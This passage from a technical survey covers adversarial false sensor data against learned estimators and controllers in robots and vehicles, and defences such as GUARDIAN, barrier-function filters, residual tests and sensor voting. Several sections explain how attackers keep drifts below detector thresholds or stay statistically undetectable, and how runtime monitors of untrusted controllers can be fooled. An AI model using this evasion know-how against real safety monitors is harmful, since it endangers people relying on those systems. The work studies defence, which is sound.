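$$x_{t+1} - (r - e) = (1 - Tk)\,\big(x_t - (r - e)\big).$$

If $Tk$ is between 0 and 2, the cart's distance from $r - e$ shrinks at every step, so the cart settles at $r - e$. The estimate there is $r$, so the controller stops correcting.

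For example, suppose the target is at 5.0 m and a wall is at 5.2 m. If the estimate is always 0.3 m too low, the cart heads for 5.3 m and hits the wall. With $T = 0.1$ s and $k = 2$ per second, about 90% of the 0.3 m shift would happen within the first second. Changing $k$ doesn't prevent the collision, because the resting point doesn't depend on $k$.

An error that changes sign at every step moves the cart a much shorter distance from the target, because each correction largely undoes the last. With the same $T$ and $k$, an error that alternates between +0.3 and −0.3 m makes the cart oscillate by only about 3 cm on either side of the target.

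A lasting error in velocity is worse than one in position. If a controller tries to hold a cart still using a velocity estimate that is too high by $e$, the cart settles at a velocity of $-e$. With the cart's difference estimator and a budget of 5 cm, the total drift is limited to about 10 cm. But the slightly nonlinear estimator allowed a lasting bias of 0.4 m/s, which would make the cart roll backwards 4 m every ten seconds while its estimated velocity stayed at zero.

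### Toppling walking robots

Real robots are harder to analyse, so researchers have trained attackers to search for harmful sequences of errors. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) did this for ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing about 50 kg. The main target was a neural network controller that ANYmal had used to walk through underground courses in a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

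The attacker was another neural network, trained in simulation by trial and error. It lost a point for every time step on which the robot had not failed, and gained smaller rewards for tilting the robot, shaking it or overloading its joints. It could alter three things:

- the robot's estimated orientation, by up to 3° in roll, pitch and yaw;
- the commanded motion, by up to 0.5 m/s in each horizontal direction and 0.5 rad/s in turning;
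- the forces on the feet, by up to 15 N along each axis.

Each of these could change by at most a tenth of its maximum per 0.02 s step. A penalty on the attacker's weights also kept its output smooth, because attackers trained without one tended to flip between the two extremes, which real estimation errors rarely do. The 3° limit was realistic, since the error peaked at almost 3° when Shi and colleagues compared the robot's own orientation estimate with motion capture on a flat indoor floor.

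No single kind of change made the robot fall, but any two together did. Shi and colleagues then combined false orientations with false commands on the real robot. It lost its balance with orientation errors of up to 3° and stayed upright with errors of up to 2°. Both results matched the simulation. An estimation error that a robot can tolerate alone can therefore make it fall when combined with an awkward command.

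Random testing would probably have missed these failures. Shi and colleagues ran four standard push tests on a simpler walking controller, with forces of up to 100 N along each axis, and saw no falls in 1,000 trials. A trained attacker with the same force limit toppled the robot every time. They also gave 100 volunteers with a robotics background five minutes each to knock over the simulated robot with a joystick, and three succeeded.

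As a defence, Shi and colleagues trained the competition controller further, with a 5% chance that the attacker would replace the usual random disturbances. New attackers then failed to topple it, in simulation and in reality, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The controller's average error in following commanded velocities changed by no more than 0.008 m/s. They acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to find every weakness.

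The study shows how a controller reacts to false estimates, but not how easily someone could cause them. The attacker changed the orientation after the estimator had computed it, so the experiment did not test how much the inertial readings would have to change to produce a 3° error.

Later studies refined the timing of such attacks. In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), optimised perturbations destabilised a simulated ANYmal after about 1.2 seconds, and it collapsed by 1.5 seconds. A second quadruped, Aliengo, lost its balance within two seconds. The perturbations rose and fell periodically, possibly in time with the robot's steps. *Keep on Going* (2025) trains an attacker against humanoid robots that also chooses when to act, since changes made while the robot is stable usually have little effect. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped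 Robots* (2026) suggests that an attacker could use a video feed to find the vulnerable moments of a stride, but does not test this.

In the most recent work, *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), attack and defence programs revise themselves in turn. False inertial readings made a humanoid fall, a filter that rejected large tilt readings failed to stop this, and a later defence succeeded. The attackers then switched to a slow drift that kept the false rotation rate below the defender's alarm threshold. The attacks, which included false motor commands as well as false readings, disrupted an undefended robot's mission in 30 of 40 runs. In 90 runs that paired a defence with an attack known to work, the robot reached its goal only 11 times. In another 30 runs, which used attacks that had failed against the undefended robot, the defended robot reached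 its goal only 14 times, so the defences may have caused some of the failures.

### GUARDIAN

A safety filter sits between the controller and the motors and replaces any action that could lead to an unsafe state. Most safety filters assume that the state is known exactly, so they are vulnerable to the same false estimates as the controller. GUARDIAN, which Rober and colleagues designed for systems with neural network estimators, checks each action against every state the system could be in. It works in five steps.

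**1. Bounds on the true reading.** If the attacker can change each sensor value by at most $\varepsilon$, the true reading lies in a box that extends $\varepsilon$ to either side of the received reading along each axis.

**2. Bounding the estimate.** CROWN, the linear relaxation method, computes a range that contains the network's output for every reading in that box. The range therefore includes the estimate the network would have returned without an attack.

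**3. Add a margin for ordinary error.** Even with unaltered readings, the network's estimate differs from the true state by up to $e_{\hat{x}}$ for each state variable. Widening the range by this amount gives a box of states, $\bar{\mathcal{X}}_t$, that contains the true state.

**4. Look up how safe each state is.** Before deployment, a program computes a value function $V$ by a method called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis. Let $c(x)$ be positive in permitted states and negative in forbidden ones, such as the distance to the edge of a runway. Let $d$ stand for disturbances such as gusts. The program starts from $V = c$ and works backwards in time, repeating

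$$V_k(x) = \min\Big(c(x),\ \max_{u}\,\min_{d}\,V_{k+1}\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\Big)$$

until the values stop changing. The result is the smallest safety margin the system will ever have if it starts in state $x$, takes the best possible actions and meets the worst possible disturbances. States with $V \ge 0$ form the safe set.

**5. Keep or replace the action.** For a proposed action $u$, the filter finds the lowest value that could follow:

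$$\Phi(\bar{\mathcal{X}}_t, u) = \min_{s \in \bar{\mathcal{X}}_t,\ d} V\big(f(s,u,d)\big).$$

If this is zero or more, the action goes ahead. If it is negative, the filter applies the action with the highest $\Phi$ instead.

A cart with position $p$ and velocity $v$ rolls towards a wall at 10 m and can brake at 1 m/s². Ignoring disturbances, $V$ is the gap that full braking would leave between the cart and the wall, $10 - p - v^2/2$. If the estimate is 9.0 m and 1.0 m/s, the gap is 0.5 m, and an ordinary filter would let the cart continue for a moment. But if the true position could differ from the estimate by 5 cm and the true velocity by 0.5 m/s, the cart might be at 9.05 m and moving at 1.5 m/s. It would then need 1.125 m to stop but have only 0.95 m, so GUARDIAN brakes at once.

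### What the theorem guarantees

In the last example, the filter applies full braking. This will stop the cart before the wall if the true state is still in the safe set, even though full braking would not be enough from the worst state in the box.

Rober and colleagues formalize this argument as a theorem. If the true state starts in the safe set and two assumptions hold, the state stays there at every later step, even when $\Phi$ is negative for every available action.

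The first assumption is that one direction of control is safe for every state the system might be in near the edge of the safe set. For example, braking harder helps a cart near a wall whatever its exact position. The assumption can fail when the cart has to steer around a post, because if the box of possible states extends to both sides of the post, the cart needs to turn left in some of those states and right in others. An engineer who has the value function can check this assumption before deployment.

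The second assumption is that the box is small enough. Whenever the filter has to intervene, every state in the box must either lie in the region near the edge covered by the first assumption or be so safe that no single action could take it out of the safe set. The size of the box depends on how sensitive the network is to the current reading, so the system must check this condition while it operates. If the check fails, the theorem gives no guarantee, and an engineer would need a fallback, such as an emergency stop.

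The proof also requires a single control input, such as a rudder angle. With one input, the safest action is the largest or smallest available, and it moves every state that matters in the same safe direction. With several inputs, the best action for the worst state in the box might be a poor one for the true state. The theorem doesn't cover such systems, though Rober and colleagues expect that the method may still work for them in practice.

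Finally, the filter needs correct values for $\varepsilon$ and $e_{\hat{x}}$. An attacker who exceeds the budget can push the true state out of the box. The bound on ordinary error, $e_{\hat{x}}$, is just as important and harder to establish, since it has to hold in every state the system might reach. For a network that receives camera images, testing can measure typical errors, but an untested image may always cause a larger one.

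### The runway test

The first experiment uses the taxiing aircraft described earlier. The network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading from a single camera image, without using earlier images. The aircraft moves at 5 m/s, its rudder can turn by up to 12° either way, and the runway extends 10 m to each side of the centreline.

When the aircraft started from the same point with GUARDIAN in place, the attack no longer steered it off the runway. Each step took about 32 ms of computation on an ordinary desktop processor, well within the 100 ms between steps.

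The run also included a case the theorem is meant to cover. Between 233 and 236 m along the runway, the network became more sensitive and the box of possible states extended beyond the safe set. The filter applied full right rudder, which was the safe direction for every state in the box. To check that this was enough, Rober and colleagues simulated 100,000 trajectories that stayed inside the computed boxes, and none left the runway. All of these trajectories were based on the readings from one attacked run, so they test the filter's logic more than its performance across different attacks.

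### The landmark experiment

The second experiment uses an estimator more like the short-history estimators attacked in other studies. A simulated robot moves in a 10 by 10 m area and measures its distance to four landmarks every 0.1 s. A network with two hidden layers of 256 units receives the last three sets of four distances and estimates the robot's position and velocity in two dimensions. The attacker can change each distance by up to 0.05 m.

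The controller tries to follow a roughly circular path. The attacker uses PGD to pull the estimate towards the centre of the circle, so the controller compensates by steering the robot outwards, towards the edge of the permitted area. The cart behaves the same way in one dimension. The robot has two control inputs, but motion along one axis doesn't affect the other, so Rober and colleagues could build a separate single-input filter for each axis.

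Researchers compared GUARDIAN with a standard filter that uses a value function but trusts the estimate. They ran each filter on 20 trajectories with the landmarks in a square and 20 with them in a triangle, where most of the landmarks lie along one diagonal. GUARDIAN kept the robot inside the area in every run, while the standard filter did not. GUARDIAN took 4.2 ms per step, less than in the runway test because the network was smaller.

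Twenty successes are limited evidence, and they all involve an attack with one particular aim. If the runs were independent random trials, they would rule out only failure rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence. The main support for GUARDIAN is therefore the theorem. The runs show that the filter can follow a path without being so cautious that it stops the robot.

**Why the triangle is worse.** The distance to a landmark changes when the robot moves directly towards or away from it, but barely changes when the robot moves slightly sideways. Suppose the robot is at the centre of a square with a landmark at each corner. The landmarks lie in two perpendicular directions, so together they measure movement equally well in every direction. If an attacker changes each distance by 5 cm, a least-squares position estimate shifts by at most about 7 cm parallel to either side of the square. If all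 four landmarks instead lie within 10° of a single line through the robot, they mainly measure movement along that line, and the same attack can shift the estimate perpendicular to it by about 29 cm.

Rober and colleagues measure this effect with the matrix

$$I(x) = \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\,J^\top J,$$

where $J$ here contains the rates at which the four distances change with the robot's position. The ratio of the matrix's larger eigenvalue to its smaller one is 1 at the centre of the square and grows as the landmarks line up. With the triangular layout, the ratio was high in parts of the area, and the estimation errors under attack were larger there, especially near the top left and bottom right of the path. GUARDIAN's boxes also grew in those regions, without any information about the landmark geometry beyond what the network had learned. The filter then kept the robot further from the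 edge.

This sensitivity comes from the sensors, so better training cannot remove it, but the network may add more. The twelve distances depend on only six numbers, the coordinates of three positions in the plane, so half of the directions in which an attacker can change the distances correspond to no possible movement of the robot. Checking the distances against one another might expose such changes. The experiment does not measure how much of the error came from these changes, because neither the attack nor CROWN's bound separates them from the others within the budget.

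Each distance stays in the window for three steps, and a real attacker can change it only once. Rober and colleagues do not state whether their attack keeps earlier changes fixed or recomputes all twelve at each step. If it recomputes them, the attacker in the experiment was stronger than a real one could be, and the errors without GUARDIAN may be overstated. The guarantee is valid either way if CROWN's box allows all twelve values to vary. If the box covered only the four newest distances, earlier changes could put the true state outside the computed range.

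The window also limits how well any filter can guard against velocity errors. Near the centre of the square, the attacker can disguise a 7 cm shift in each position. The formula for the coasting cart then gives an unavoidable velocity error of about 0.7 m/s along each axis for three readings over 0.2 s. A safe filter must allow for at least this much error, however good the network is.

### Filters based on control barrier functions

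Control barrier functions are the main alternative to reachability analysis, and they don't require computing the whole future. The engineer chooses a function $h(x)$ that is positive inside the safe region and limits how fast it can fall, with a tighter limit as $h$ approaches zero. If a cart's motor sets its speed and its position $x$ must stay below 1 m, one choice is $h = 1 - x$. The filter then limits the speed to $1 - x$ metres per second, so the cart slows down as it approaches 1 m and never crosses it.

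If the filter uses an estimate, the speed limit becomes $1 - \hat{x}$. An estimate that is $\delta$ too low lets the cart move as far as $1 + \delta$. The simplest remedy is to subtract a fixed margin $\gamma$, which lowers the limit to $1 - \hat{x} - \gamma$. The cart can then reach at most $1 - \gamma + \delta$, so it is safe as long as the error is no larger than the margin. If the error is larger, the cart can overshoot by up to the difference.

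Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, prove a general version of this for what they call robust control barrier functions. The system stays in the original safe set if the error is below a certain threshold, and in a somewhat larger set if the error is between that threshold and a second, higher one. An engineer can build the filter without knowing the size of the error, but needs a bound on it to work out which guarantee applies.

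They tested the method with estimates designed to place the robot further from danger than it was. With an error setting of only 0.1, an ordinary barrier function let the robot leave a simulated corridor with walls at ±1. Robust versions kept it inside until the error setting passed a threshold that depended on the margin. But with a large margin and an error setting of 0.1, the robot stayed near the middle of the corridor and hardly followed its intended path. Very large margins can even reduce robustness, because the filter's actions then change sharply with small changes in the estimate.

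*Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2025) reduces this caution by adjusting the margin as the robot moves. At each step, the program samples states around the estimate, measures how much the control action would vary between them, and sets the margin accordingly. Sampling is fast but can miss the worst state. When the error is large, the guarantee again covers only an enlarged set.

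*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) describes an older method that tightens the barrier condition in proportion to a known error bound for each estimate. If the bound is too large, there may be no action that satisfies the condition.

Rober and colleagues compared GUARDIAN with all three on a system with one state variable that must stay between −1 and 1. They chose a sensor whose accuracy varies greatly. A 0.1 change in the reading moves the estimate by about 0.4 near the lower limit but only about 0.02 near the upper one. The controller first aims for −0.95 and then for 0.95, while a constant false signal pushes the true state as low as the budget allows.

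| Filter | Reading changed by 0.1 | Reading changed by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| GUARDIAN | Safe; intervenes at the lower limit and lets the estimate reach the upper target | Safe |
| Measurement-robust barrier function | Safe, but more cautious than GUARDIAN | The filter cannot always find a permitted action |
| Robust barrier function with a fixed margin | Safe, but equally cautious at both limits | Guarantee covers only an enlarged set |
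| Robust barrier function with an adjusted margin | Crosses the lower limit | Guarantee covers only an enlarged set |

The comparison favours GUARDIAN because the sensor's accuracy is so uneven, which puts any method with a fixed margin at a disadvantage. The other methods were also not designed for attacks, as Rober and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the measurement-robust filter received the same error bounds as GUARDIAN and did worse, so better information does not fully explain the difference.

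In this one-dimensional system, GUARDIAN's guarantee holds unless the box of possible states extends past both −0.9899 and 0.9899. If it extends past only one, the filter can push the system the other way.

Barrier functions have one practical advantage over GUARDIAN's value function, which usually requires a grid over all the state variables to compute. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million points and six need a trillion. Rober and colleagues plan to replace the grid with learned approximations, which would make larger systems practical, but the guarantee would then also depend on the approximation's accuracy.

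### Verifying the whole loop before deployment

A filter acts during operation. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) uses similar mathematics before deployment to check whether an existing controller needs a filter. Its method, RoVer-CoRe, treats the estimator and controller as fixed parts of the system, so only the disturbances and the estimation error can vary. The paper writes the estimate as $\hat{x} = x + e$, with a limit on each component of the error $e$. The method works backwards from the forbidden states to find every starting state from which some permitted sequence of errors leads to failure.

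Lin and colleagues applied this to a similar taxiing aircraft. They measured the network's errors on a set of test images and chose limits that contained a given share of them. An aircraft that started on the centreline was provably safe for 20 seconds when the limits covered 99.68% of the errors, but the same controller was no longer safe when they covered 99.7%. The method then found other settings of the controller's two gains that were safe.

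It also showed that a controller set to react too strongly to the estimated distance from the centreline over-corrects when that distance is false, and steers the aircraft off the runway. If the controller reacts too strongly to the estimated heading, the aircraft drifts sideways while the estimate shows it pointing straight ahead, much like the cart that rolls while its estimated velocity is zero.

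In a second case, a rover drives in the dark with a position error that grows by 0.1 m per second along each axis until it turns on its headlights. Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from each starting state, but the simulations missed many of the unsafe states that RoVer-CoRe found. They also used RoVer-CoRe to calculate how long the rover could safely leave its lights off. In a simplified version with one obstacle, the set of states that NNV 2.0, an established verification tool, marked as potentially unsafe was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large, because the tool's approximation errors built up over time.

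RoVer-CoRe checks many starting states at once and needs no computation on the vehicle. However, its guarantee holds only if the estimator's errors stay within the assumed limits. At ten images per second, a 20-second run contains 200 images. If they resemble the test set, the errors on about 0.6 of them, on average, will exceed limits that cover 99.68% of errors. An attacker can also cause errors far larger than any in a test set of unaltered images. To cover attacks, an engineer would need limits on the error under any permitted change, in every state the aircraft might reach. GUARDIAN doesn't need limits for every state because it computes the range only for the reading it has just received.

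### Statistical error bounds

When engineers cannot prove a limit on the ordinary error, they can estimate one from data using conformal prediction, which requires few assumptions. They record $N$ runs of the system, find the largest estimation error in each, and sort these errors from smallest to largest. The error at position $(N+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, bounds the largest error in a new run with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. With 1,999 runs and $\alpha = 0.05$, the bound is the 1,900th error.

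A single bound for all states can be very loose, because errors are often much larger in some states than in others. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng et al., 2025) divides the states into regions and computes a separate bound for each. Each of the $M$ regions is allowed a failure probability of $\alpha/M$, to keep the overall probability at $\alpha$. An optimiser chooses the regions so that the bounds are tight where the system spends most of its time, particularly early in a run, because early uncertainty grows. A verification program then combines the bounds with the system's dynamics to calculate where the system could be at each step.

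One test of this method used a simulated car that has to build up speed in a valley to climb a hill. A network estimated the car's position from a single blurred image, while the controller received the true velocity. With seven regions, the largest range of possible states over 90 steps was 0.115, compared with 0.225 for an earlier method whose bounds varied with time instead of state, but the calculation took about five times as long.

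These ranges contain the whole run with 95% probability, but only if new runs come from the same source as the recorded ones. The technical condition is exchangeability, which means that the order of the runs carries no information. An attacker breaks this condition by choosing the errors. Recording runs under attack would not solve the problem, because the ranges would then apply only to that attack.

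A statistical bound could still supply the margin for ordinary error in GUARDIAN, with CROWN covering the attacker's changes. The combined guarantee would hold with high probability rather than with certainty. But an attacker could undermine it by steering an aircraft towards the edge of the runway, where few of the recorded runs went and the network's ordinary error may be larger than estimated. Engineers who set the margin this way should therefore also record runs that start near the edge of the safe set.

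## Checking readings against each other and against the past

Safety filters limit the damage from a false estimate but do not check whether the readings are false. Inconsistencies in the readings can sometimes reveal this. For example, a cart cannot jump half a metre in a tenth of a second, and two sensors that measure the same position should roughly agree.

### Residual tests

A residual test raises an alarm when readings differ too much from predictions based on earlier readings. A Kalman filter already computes these differences, but a plain network needs a separate predictor, such as a simple motion model or a second network trained to forecast readings.

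Suppose that ordinary noise gives Gaussian residuals with standard deviation $\sigma$. The simplest test raises an alarm whenever a single residual is larger than some threshold. For a sensor that takes ten readings per second, the choice of threshold has these effects:

| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Chance of flagging a change of 1σ | Change of 3σ | Change of 5σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
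| 2σ | 2.2 seconds | 16% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 3σ | 37 seconds | 2.3% | 50% | 98% |
| 4σ | 26 minutes | 0.1% | 16% | 84% |
| 5σ | 2 days | 0.003% | 2.3% | 50% |

An operator who tolerates only one false alarm every two days misses half of the 5σ changes and almost every change as small as the noise.

Adding up residuals over time helps against changes that persist. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total

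$$S_t = \max\big(0,\ S_{t-1} + r_t/\sigma - 0.5\big)$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds 5, say, with a second total for negative residuals. If an attack shifts every residual by $\sigma$, the total grows by about 0.5 per reading and the alarm comes after about ten readings. The single-reading test with a 3σ threshold would take 44 on average, with a similar rate of false alarms. But if the shift is smaller than 0.5σ, the total tends to fall back to zero. An attacker who knows the settings can stay below that level, and lowering it causes more false alarms unless the operator also raises the alarm threshold, which slows detection.

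The residual can also disappear while the attack continues. If an attacker adds 5 cm to every position reading, the first residual is about 5 cm, but the Kalman filter then moves its estimate towards the false position. The readings soon match those expected from a cart that really is 5 cm further along.

A test is more likely to catch patterns that no real motion produces. For example, the alternating 5 cm attack described earlier changed $y_1 - 2y_2 + y_3$ by 20 cm, and for a coasting cart only noise moves this expression away from zero. If each reading has noise of 1 cm, the expression has a standard deviation of 2.4 cm, and a 20 cm change is unmistakable. With noise of 5 cm, the standard deviation is 12 cm, so a single window would look fairly ordinary, but a test for the alternating pattern over many readings would soon detect it. Residual tests can therefore compensate for some of a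 network's needless sensitivity to windows that no real motion produces. They help much less with the error floor, which comes from changes that look like real motion.

In *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems*, Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2025) prove limits on false alarms and missed attacks for linear systems. Their test compares the newest sample with a weighted combination of the few before it, and setting its threshold requires only an upper bound on the strength of the noise. The proof that false alarms are rare assumes that the attacker acts only intermittently, while the proof for missed attacks requires the attack's energy to be above a certain minimum. Weak attacks therefore remain a problem here too.

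### Attacks that no detector can reliably notice

Some attacks defeat every possible test, including tests that nobody has invented yet. A simplified cart near the top of a hill shows how. Left alone, its distance from the top grows by 10% at each step, so a controller has to keep pushing it back:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.1\,x_t + u_t + w_t, \qquad u_t = -0.6\,y_t,$$

where $w_t$ represents gusts. The attacker subtracts $s_t$ from each reading, starting with 1 mm and increasing it by 10% per step, so that $s_{t+1} = 1.1\,s_t$. The readings then describe an imaginary cart at $e_t = x_t - s_t$, and subtracting one equation from the other gives

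$$e_{t+1} = 1.1\,e_t + u_t + w_t.$$

This is the equation of an unattacked cart. The controller holds the imaginary cart near the top while the real one rolls away, and after 73 steps the two are more than a metre apart. The only evidence in the readings is the initial jump of 1 mm. If gusts typically move the cart by 1 cm per step, the best possible detector has a detection rate at most 4 percentage points above its false-alarm rate, however long it runs.

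Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, generalise this to nonlinear systems that use cameras as well as simpler sensors. Let $P_t$ be the probability distribution of all readings up to step $t$ in normal operation and $Q_t$ their distribution under attack. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}$, measures how much two distributions differ and is zero if they are identical. If

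$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\,\|\,P_t) \le \log\frac{1}{1-\eta^2}$$

at every step, no detector's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than $\eta$. (The original calls this number $\epsilon$, but it has nothing to do with the attacker's budget.)

They then give conditions under which such an attack exists and still drives the system far from where it should be. The system must diverge without control, the controller must normally bring it back quickly, and neither the dynamics nor the controller's response can curve too sharply. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a system that fails them may still be vulnerable.

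Instability helps the attacker because the system's own dynamics enlarge a small false displacement. Without instability, as with an object on level ground with friction, the displacement does not grow by itself. The attacker would have to keep enlarging it, and each addition would leave a trace in the residuals. A good controller also helps the attacker. In a nonlinear system, the false trajectory differs slightly from a normal one, and a controller that corrects errors quickly removes the difference before a detector can use it.

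The attacker has to know the system's dynamics and be able to falsify every sensor that would expose the deception. That is enough for a linear system, but for a nonlinear one the strongest guarantee also requires an accurate estimate of the true state, which the attacker can compute from the real readings before replacing them. Without that estimate, the attacker has to trade stealth against damage. The attacker also needs convincing images of the false state, though not the weights of the network that interprets them. Khazraei and colleagues prove that suitable images exist but give no general way to make them.

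In one simulation, a car travelled at 25 m/s and used a camera to help it stay in its lane. The attack falsified the car's heading by 0.001 radians and gradually shifted the camera images, as if the car were moving sideways at about 2.5 cm per second. The car left the centre of the road. Over 1,000 runs, two standard detectors, one of them a CUSUM test, raised alarms no more often during the attack than before it.

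These attacks change each reading by a growing amount, with no limit on the total change. A cap of 5 cm would stop the hill attack from growing once the real cart was 5 cm from its apparent position. Even holding the change at 5 cm would look like an unexplained push of 5 mm at every step, which a CUSUM test could eventually detect. A check that caps the total change would therefore be useful, but it needs a reference that the attacker cannot shift along with the readings.

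### Outvoting false sensors

Extra sensors can provide a reference for checking readings if the attacker controls only a few of them. Fawzi and colleagues showed that, for a linear system with a known model and noise-free readings, the state can be recovered despite any $q$ corrupted sensors if and only if the system remains observable after any $2q$ sensors are removed.

To see where the factor of two comes from, suppose that after removing some $2q$ sensors, the rest cannot distinguish state A from state B. Suppose also that $q$ of the removed sensors report what they would read in state A, and the other $q$ report what they would read in state B. The system could be in state A with the attacker controlling the second group, or in state B with the attacker controlling the first. The readings are identical in both cases, so no method can tell which is true. This ambiguity cannot arise if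 the system remains observable after any $2q$ sensors are removed. Any two states that each fit all but $q$ sensors must agree on all but $2q$, and the remaining sensors allow only one state.

If three sensors measure the same position, the system can withstand an attack on one of them, because removing any two still leaves one, which is enough to determine the position. Taking the median of the three readings limits the effect of such an attack. If the unaltered readings would be 2.00, 2.01 and 2.02 m and the attacker changes the last to 9.00 m, the median is still 2.01 m. Changing it to −50 m gives a median of 2.00 m. Whatever the attacker does to that reading, the median stays within the range of the two unaltered ones. The mean of 2.00, 2.01 and 9.00 m is 4.34 m. A network trained to minimise squared error on three equally noisy sensors would learn something close to the mean, so redundant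 sensors do not protect a learned estimator unless its design or training uses the redundancy to limit the effect of altered readings.

Now let the attacker add 5 cm to all three readings, giving 2.05, 2.06 and 2.07 m. The median moves from 2.01 to 2.06 m. In general,

$$\mathrm{median}(y_1+\varepsilon,\ y_2+\varepsilon,\ y_3+\varepsilon) = \mathrm{median}(y_1,y_2,y_3) + \varepsilon.$$

The sensors agree with each other as well as before, so comparing them does not reveal the change. The median does not magnify the change, but a velocity calculated from successive medians can be as wrong as one calculated from a single sensor. Over three time steps, the floor is still 0.5 m/s. Voting protects against large changes to a few sensors, but not against small changes to all of them.

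**Safety monitors.** *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) applies the recovery theorem to monitors that watch an untrusted learned controller and switch to a verified fallback when the system nears danger. Such a monitor needs only the quantities that define safety, so the condition it requires is weaker than the one for recovering the whole state. Without measurement noise, it can guarantee safety against $q$ corrupted channels, without intervening when the system is well inside the safe region, if and only if the parts of the state that become unobservable after removing any $2q$ channels have no effect on the safety quantities. The proof that this condition is necessary also assumes that the attacker can influence the learned controller enough to push the system in an unobservable direction.

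The example is a simulated mobile network with six cells in a ring and eight measurement channels. The monitor tolerates one corrupted channel when safety depends on the load in every cell, two when it depends on the load in a single cell, and three when it depends only on the total load. Trusted sensors can help even more, because once they alone determine the state, the monitor can tolerate corruption in every other channel. In this network, adding a third trusted counter raised the number of corrupted channels the monitor could tolerate from two to six.

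Below these limits, several states fit the same readings. In one simulated attack, a monitor that relied on the candidate state the attacker preferred never intervened, and the load deviation reached 52.9, where anything above 1 is unsafe. A monitor that checked every candidate, and intervened if any was close to danger, kept the peak at 0.58. However, an attacker can force this monitor to switch to the fallback by driving the system near the boundary. With noise, the condition is still necessary but no longer guarantees safety. It is also sensitive to errors in the system model. Al-Eryani found that errors of a fraction of a per cent changed the calculated number of tolerable channels by a factor of three.

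### Removing false readings before estimation

*Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* uses two learned models to screen sensor readings before they reach the estimator. The first, an anomaly detector trained on normal data, rejects sequences that no real trajectory would produce. An attacker can still substitute readings from a different but possible route, so the second model, a random forest (which combines many decision trees), uses data accepted at earlier steps to predict what an uncompromised sensor should read now. The system discards any sensor whose reading is further from the prediction than 99.9% of unaltered readings were in training.

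In simulations, 50 sensors measured a vehicle's position, and the attacker replaced the readings of 40 with readings from other routes. The remaining error was the same, to the reported precision, as that of an estimator given the list of sensors that had not been attacked.

The method tolerated 40 false sensors out of 50 with the help of a prediction based on readings accepted earlier. This is consistent with the recovery theorem, which rules out guaranteed recovery once half the sensors are false, because the theorem assumes no knowledge of the state from before the window. The simulated sensors also took a reading every millisecond, so the vehicle hardly moved between predictions. The method would presumably do worse with slower sensors, or against an attacker who had controlled most of them from the beginning.

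An attacker who knows about the screening can place all the false readings just inside the permitted range. A further check counts how many sensors differ from the prediction by similar amounts. If there are more than uncompromised sensors would normally produce, it removes the excess readings. The attacker then does best by spreading the false readings across the permitted range without exceeding the expected counts. The table gives the estimator's normalised error, in units of $10^{-5}$, under the worst attack on each version of the screening. A lower percentage means the check removes excess readings more readily. All three versions with the check also use a narrower permitted range.

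| Surplus check | No attack | 40 of 50 sensors attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 83.4 |
| 80% | 4.15 | 44.7 |
| 60% | 5.24 | 18.6 |
| 40% | 7.14 | 9.33 |

The strictest version reduced the worst-case error almost ninefold but tripled the error in normal operation, because it also discards genuine readings. When the attacker always pushed in the same direction, errors built up only slowly. With the 60% setting, the error after 300,000 steps was about three times the error after 150 steps. However, the experiments combined the accepted readings with a statistical formula, and the paper gives no results for a neural estimator.

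### Probing for false sensors

In *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*, Andersson and Dán (2026) use control actions to produce evidence of an attack, whereas most detectors wait for it. Their program tracks the probability that each sensor is under attack and updates it with alarms from a CUSUM detector. When it is unsure about a sensor, it computes two state estimates, one with that sensor and one without. It then chooses a control action that keeps the system safe under both estimates and for which the two predict very different next readings. That next reading shows which estimate is more believable.

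Probing depends on the system's being nonlinear. Write the dynamics as $x_{t+1} = f(x_t) + g(x_t)\,u_t$. For two estimates $\hat{x}^0$ and $\hat{x}^1$, the difference between the predicted next states is

$$f(\hat{x}^0) - f(\hat{x}^1) + \big[g(\hat{x}^0) - g(\hat{x}^1)\big]\,u_t.$$

For a cart on a level track, a push has the same effect wherever the cart is, so the bracket is zero and no choice of $u_t$ helps. If the cart carries an upright pole, the effect of a push depends on the pole's angle, so a push can help show which angle is right.

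They tested this on a simulated cart and pole with a wheel encoder, a camera and an inertial sensor. False offsets affected one sensor, two overlapping sensors or all three in turn, with 50 ten-second runs per scenario. During the longer attacks, the pole fell in every run with every comparison method. Those methods either gave suspicious readings less weight or ignored all the sensors and relied on predictions, which drifted. Identifying and disabling individual sensors led to far fewer failures, and probing reduced them further, especially when the attack involved several sensors. After an encoder attack ended, for example, probing showed sooner that the encoder was reliable, so the controller could use it again.

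The false signals in these tests were constant offsets that did not respond to the probing. An attacker who knew the control action and the system's dynamics could try to adjust the false readings to match, but Andersson and Dán did not test that. Their attacker could alter any sensor but not the control commands.

### What a longer history reveals

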